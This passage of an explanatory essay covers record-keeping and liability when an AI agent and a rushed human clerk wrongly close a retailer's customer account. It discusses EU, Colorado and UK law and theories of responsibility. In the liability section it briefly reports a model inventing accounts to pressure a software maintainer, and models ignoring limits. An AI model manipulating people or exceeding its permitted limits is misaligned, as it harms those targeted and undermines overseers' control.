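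| Human approval | What the screen showed, the options on it, the time taken, the workload and any changes | A two-line summary with buttons for "approve" and "reject". Four seconds, file not opened, 212th proposal of the shift, no changes |
| Execution | What the system actually did | Closed the account and canceled a $40 gift balance |

We can find some answers without rerunning the pipeline. The agent could have proposed a freeze, but the clerk had no button for one. The clerk approved a closure, but the account system also canceled a gift balance that the screen didn't show, so nobody approved the cancellation.

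To answer other questions, the auditor would need to rerun the agent, for example with a year of orders instead of a month. The clerk is harder to test this way, because a person who sees the same file again may remember it and will probably read it more carefully with an auditor in the room. The best substitute is the rate at which clerks catch planted mistakes under normal working conditions, so the committee's evidence belongs in the record.

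A record like this holds a lot of personal data about the customer and some about the clerk. The retailer could reasonably keep the whole record for as long as customers can complain, and after that only the versions and settings.

### What an activity log leaves out

An ordinary activity log for the same closure might contain four lines:

- 14:01:58 Fraud score retrieved: 0.93
- 14:02:03 Closure proposed
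- 14:02:07 Closure approved, user 118
- 14:02:09 Account closed

Every line of the record is accurate, but it leaves out the threshold, the eleven missing months of orders and the lack of a freeze button, and user 118 is the only person in it.

The order of the log's lines may also lead readers to infer the wrong causes. Suppose the head of policy had lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 at 13:55. Anyone reading the log would suspect that this change caused the account closure seven minutes later, but the account scored 0.93, above both thresholds. An engineer chose the one-month default two years ago, so no log shows that choice near the closure. Yet in the reruns imagined earlier, giving the agent a year of orders instead of a month cut the rate at which it proposed closure from 90% to 70%.

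### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, noticing substantial modifications, and monitoring the system in use. The Article defines what to log mostly by purpose, and sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require the logs to show how long those people took or what they saw.

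Organizations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Article 26, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also provide competent human oversight and inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Most had been due that August. They now start on December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender that installs a credit-scoring system in November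 2027 could run it for years without the logs.

The Colorado General Assembly chose a longer period, requiring companies that use covered software to keep records for at least three years after each consequential decision. Developers must keep theirs for three years after creating them. The records must be "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", and the statute's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and notes on changes made to reduce harm. Developers must also tell the companies that use their software about material updates, and the definition of an update includes changes to default settings. If an outside developer had switched the order-history tool from a year to a month, the developer might have had to tell the retailer.

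The statute's examples would fill in the set-up row of the table and little else. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) notes that the new law drops the annual impact assessments and risk management programs that the old one required. Those were a likely source for the deployment-approval row. However, the presumption of influence in the draft rules gives companies a reason to keep fuller records of human approval.

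Enforcement may be lenient at first. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general intends to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but complains that this promise is not binding.

Zweifel-Keegan explains that people in California can ask a business for the specific output about them and how the business used it. The business can't answer without having kept the output, so the right to an explanation is in effect a duty to keep records, at least for decisions the regulations cover.

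### Proposals for fuller records

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from confusion over roles and from oversight that nobody exercises. It proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, the software's intended and actual roles, and each point where a person could have intervened.

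These are good additions. The proposal's last field, "final decision ownership", is more doubtful. The retailer would enter the clerk's name, and the entry would look like a finding though it is only the company's opinion. Trading reports have a similar weakness. It would be safer to record what each person saw and could do, and leave the conclusion to whoever investigates.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records from which someone could calculate responsibility. By provenance they mean a traceable account of how each component, and the party behind it, contributed to an outcome. They define a party's causal contribution as

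κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same case with that party's decisions neutralized).

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed person in that role should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. This standard prevents a company from escaping responsibility by keeping poor documentation. The shares must add up to 1, and any remainder goes to institutions, such as certifiers, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

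Suppose the retailer's clerk approves everything, so the honest customer's account closes in 90% of reruns. A threshold of 0.95 would have reduced that rate to zero, so the head of policy's κ is 0.9. The engineer who set the one-month default has a κ of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If both should have foreseen the harm and nobody else shares the blame, the head of policy gets 82% of it and the engineer 18%.

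The clerk's share depends on what "neutralized" means. If it means that nobody approves, the account stays open and the clerk's κ is 0.9, which changes the three shares to 45%, 45% and 10%. If it means replacing the clerk with an automatic "yes", the clerk's κ and share are both 0. Hu and colleagues require the change to preserve the party's role, but a clerk's role could be either to permit closures or to catch mistakes, so the formula is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

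Hu and colleagues accept that κ can't be read off raw logs, and say that engineers have to document which components depend on which before anything goes wrong. As a first step, they trained monitors to spot failing runs early. Among web-browsing runs in which the agent soon went back to the home page, the estimated risk of failure was 0.857, compared with 0.038 for runs with a search suited to the task. That difference could help stop a run in time, but it is weak evidence of cause, since an agent may go back to the home page because it is already lost. They also attribute one risky pattern to the developer of a tool and another to the platform's operator, but they base this on their reading of the patterns and did not rerun the case with either party's choices changed.

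They also answer the objection that such records cost too much and favor large companies. They argue that the real obstacle to using agents is a lack of trust, which good records would reduce. This may be true of hospitals and banks, but a retailer that can already close accounts cheaply and with few complaints has less to gain.

### Records that stop at the company's edge

So far we have assumed that the retailer owns every part of the pipeline. More realistically, it buys the fraud score from one company and rents the agent's model from another, which runs the model on a third company's servers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that most work on accountability looks at one organization at a time and therefore misses how such arrangements work.

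Each company can usually see only its direct partners and perhaps their partners. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The retailer knows that the score was 0.93 but not what went into it. The model's developer knows how it trained the model but may not know that anyone uses it to close accounts. Neither can assess the risk properly, because that takes knowledge of both the model and its use.

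The horizon also affects what companies keep. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't know whom it may have to answer to can't know which information to retain, or in what form. Suppose the scoring company deletes its inputs after six months and the customer complains in the eighth month. An auditor could still rerun the steps that followed the score of 0.93, but couldn't check whether that score was right. If the developer has withdrawn the model by then, the auditor can't rerun the agent either, even if the retailer recorded the version number.

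Contracts often make this worse. Cobbe and colleagues describe large providers that reserve the right to change or cancel a service at will while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when it is used. Courts can look past such terms. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to who controls the processing in practice than to the roles the contract assigns.

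The July amendments to the AI Act address part of the problem. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If a company turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing. But the original provider can avoid this second duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and many will presumably do so.

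The retailer could take a simpler step now by requiring each supplier to keep its part of the record under the same case number and for the same period. A small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get this from a large cloud company, which is a reason for regulators to require it.

### Too many people, or nobody

Even a complete record shows only what people did and knew, not who should answer for the outcome. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) is the classic account of the problem of many hands in government. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person could have known, and blaming the whole organization excuses everyone in it. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, asking whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

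The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) extended the problem to software, which teams usually build, often using other organizations' components. Cobbe and colleagues think her account now needs to be extended further, because those organizations keep control of their components and continue to change them.

The retailer can answer Thompson's questions if it has kept the record. The head of policy and the clerk both helped to cause the closure. The head of policy knew that any threshold would catch some honest customers. The clerk didn't know that eleven months of orders were missing, and had no time to find out.

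Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, described the opposite problem, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

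One reply is that people can control a risk without being able to predict each result. If the retailer knows that 30 in every 1,000 proposals are wrong and lets them all through, it has accepted about 30 wrong closures per 1,000, although it can't say whose. The gap then covers only the kinds of behavior that nobody had reason to expect. Matthias could answer that even careful testers encounter such behavior, as AISI did when its test results were worse than it had anticipated.

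*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from other kinds of responsibility, such as the duty to explain what happened. If a careful retailer's agent does something truly unexpected, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a healthy tree falls on a car. The customer still needs an explanation and the account back, and the retailer can provide both.

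### The moral crumple zone

A more common danger is that blame lands on the nearest person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares a human operator who is blamed despite having had little control to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its owners.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Much of the early criticism fell on the operators, although the designers had decided what the light would indicate.

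The idea is hard to apply mainly because operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also faulted Uber for weak safety procedures and for failing to guard against this kind of inattention. The driver deserved some of the blame, but it is hard to believe that no one else did.

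The retailer's four-line log is a small example of a crumple zone. Better records would protect the clerk only if they also covered the working conditions. If the company logged the four seconds but not the 211 earlier proposals or the two-line summary, it would have stronger evidence against the clerk than it does now.

### The UK statement on liability

Courts have to decide who pays even when blame is unclear. On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group chaired by a senior judge, published a legal statement on unintended harms caused by AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which covers the private law of England and Wales. It isn't binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, but judges may find it persuasive.

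Freshfields' summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), starts from the principle that AI systems have no legal personality, so only people and organizations can be liable. Contracts generally settle how liability is divided between companies in a supply chain. Where no contract applies, the usual claim is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a careless breach of that duty, and foreseeable harm caused by the breach. An employer can also be liable for its employees' careless use of AI.

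The UKJT thinks the but-for test generally copes with AI, but accepts that a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what would otherwise have happened. The Law Gazette reports a warning that "liability gaps" may emerge for this reason. The law firm A&O Shearman accordingly lists record-keeping among the practical safeguards. A retailer could show whether a year of orders would have saved the account if it had the full record, but not if it had only four lines of log. But the retailer with the shorter record may be better off in court, since the customer normally has to prove causation. A judge can draw an adverse inference from missing evidence, though this is less likely if the company never had a duty to keep it.

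A knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's independent decision is an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. Similarly, a developer is usually not liable when a criminal misuses its AI, unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the developer should have prevented the misuse.

The UKJT concludes that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The AI's own choice therefore would not usually break the chain of causation as a human decision can, even though an AI is more like a human decision-maker than a knife is. Part of the reason is policy, because otherwise there might be nobody to hold responsible.

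Greater autonomy makes each act harder to predict, which helps the developer's defense, but it also makes it more obvious that the system might do something harmful. Much will depend on how a court describes the "kind" of act. Before July 2026, few people would have foreseen that a model would invent accounts to pressure a software maintainer, but many would have foreseen that a model told to hack might attack the wrong target. Published incidents also narrow the defense, because later developers can't easily call the same behavior unforeseeable.

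Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be held responsible than companies that build narrow applications or use them carelessly. That seems right for the account closure, because the retailer chose the threshold, the tools and the screen. It seems harder to defend when the fault is a general tendency of the model, such as ignoring limits, that only its developer could have trained out.

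### Does anyone need to find the decider?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Enterprise liability is the broader idea that a business should bear the costs of the risks it profits from. Either would let the retailer's customer recover damages without having to establish which layer made the decision.

The case for this approach is strongest when the evidence is statistical. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 closures are wrong, and each costs the customer $200. Checking a full year of orders would cost the retailer $2,000 per 1,000 accounts and prevent 12 of the 30 wrong closures, so the check is worth adding because it avoids $2,400 of harm. Under ordinary negligence rules, however, each customer would have to show that the check would probably have saved their account. The chance is only 12 in 30, or 40%, so all 30 could lose their claims,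 and the retailer would have no financial reason to add the check.

Under strict liability, the retailer would pay $6,000 without the check or $5,600 with it, including the check's cost, so it would choose the check without anyone investigating. A full record would also solve the problem, because an auditor could rerun all 30 cases and find the 12.

Strict liability also has limits. If only half of the customers claimed, the check would save the retailer $1,200 but cost $2,000, so the retailer would not run it. Somebody must also choose which company in the chain pays. Strict liability is also rare for software. In the UK, according to Freshfields, strict product liability is likely to apply mainly to AI inside physical products. For other AI, if nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means on the customer. Colorado has also kept fault as the main basis for liability.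 In discrimination cases, developers and the companies that use their software share liability in proportion to fault, according to 葉安庭 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report.

Those who want a named decider care more about conduct than compensation. A company that pays $6,000 a year may treat the payment as a running cost, while a head of policy who has to defend the number 0.9 in person will probably think harder about it. Some evidence supports this. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that accountability improves thinking only under certain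 conditions, chiefly when people know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached a judgment. People who learn this afterwards tend to defend what they have already done.

This suggests naming people as responsible for choices they have time to consider. The head of policy should sign for the threshold, and the committee's chair for the evidence behind the deployment. The clerk has four seconds a case, so naming the clerk for each closure would do little good and would mostly create someone to blame. If the retailer wants the clerk to answer for closures, it first has to provide the file, the freeze button and enough time to use them.

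The retailer shouldn't wait for any of this before compensating the customer. It can reopen the account and restore the $40 on the day it learns that the customer was honest, and work out afterwards whether to change the threshold, the tool or the screen.
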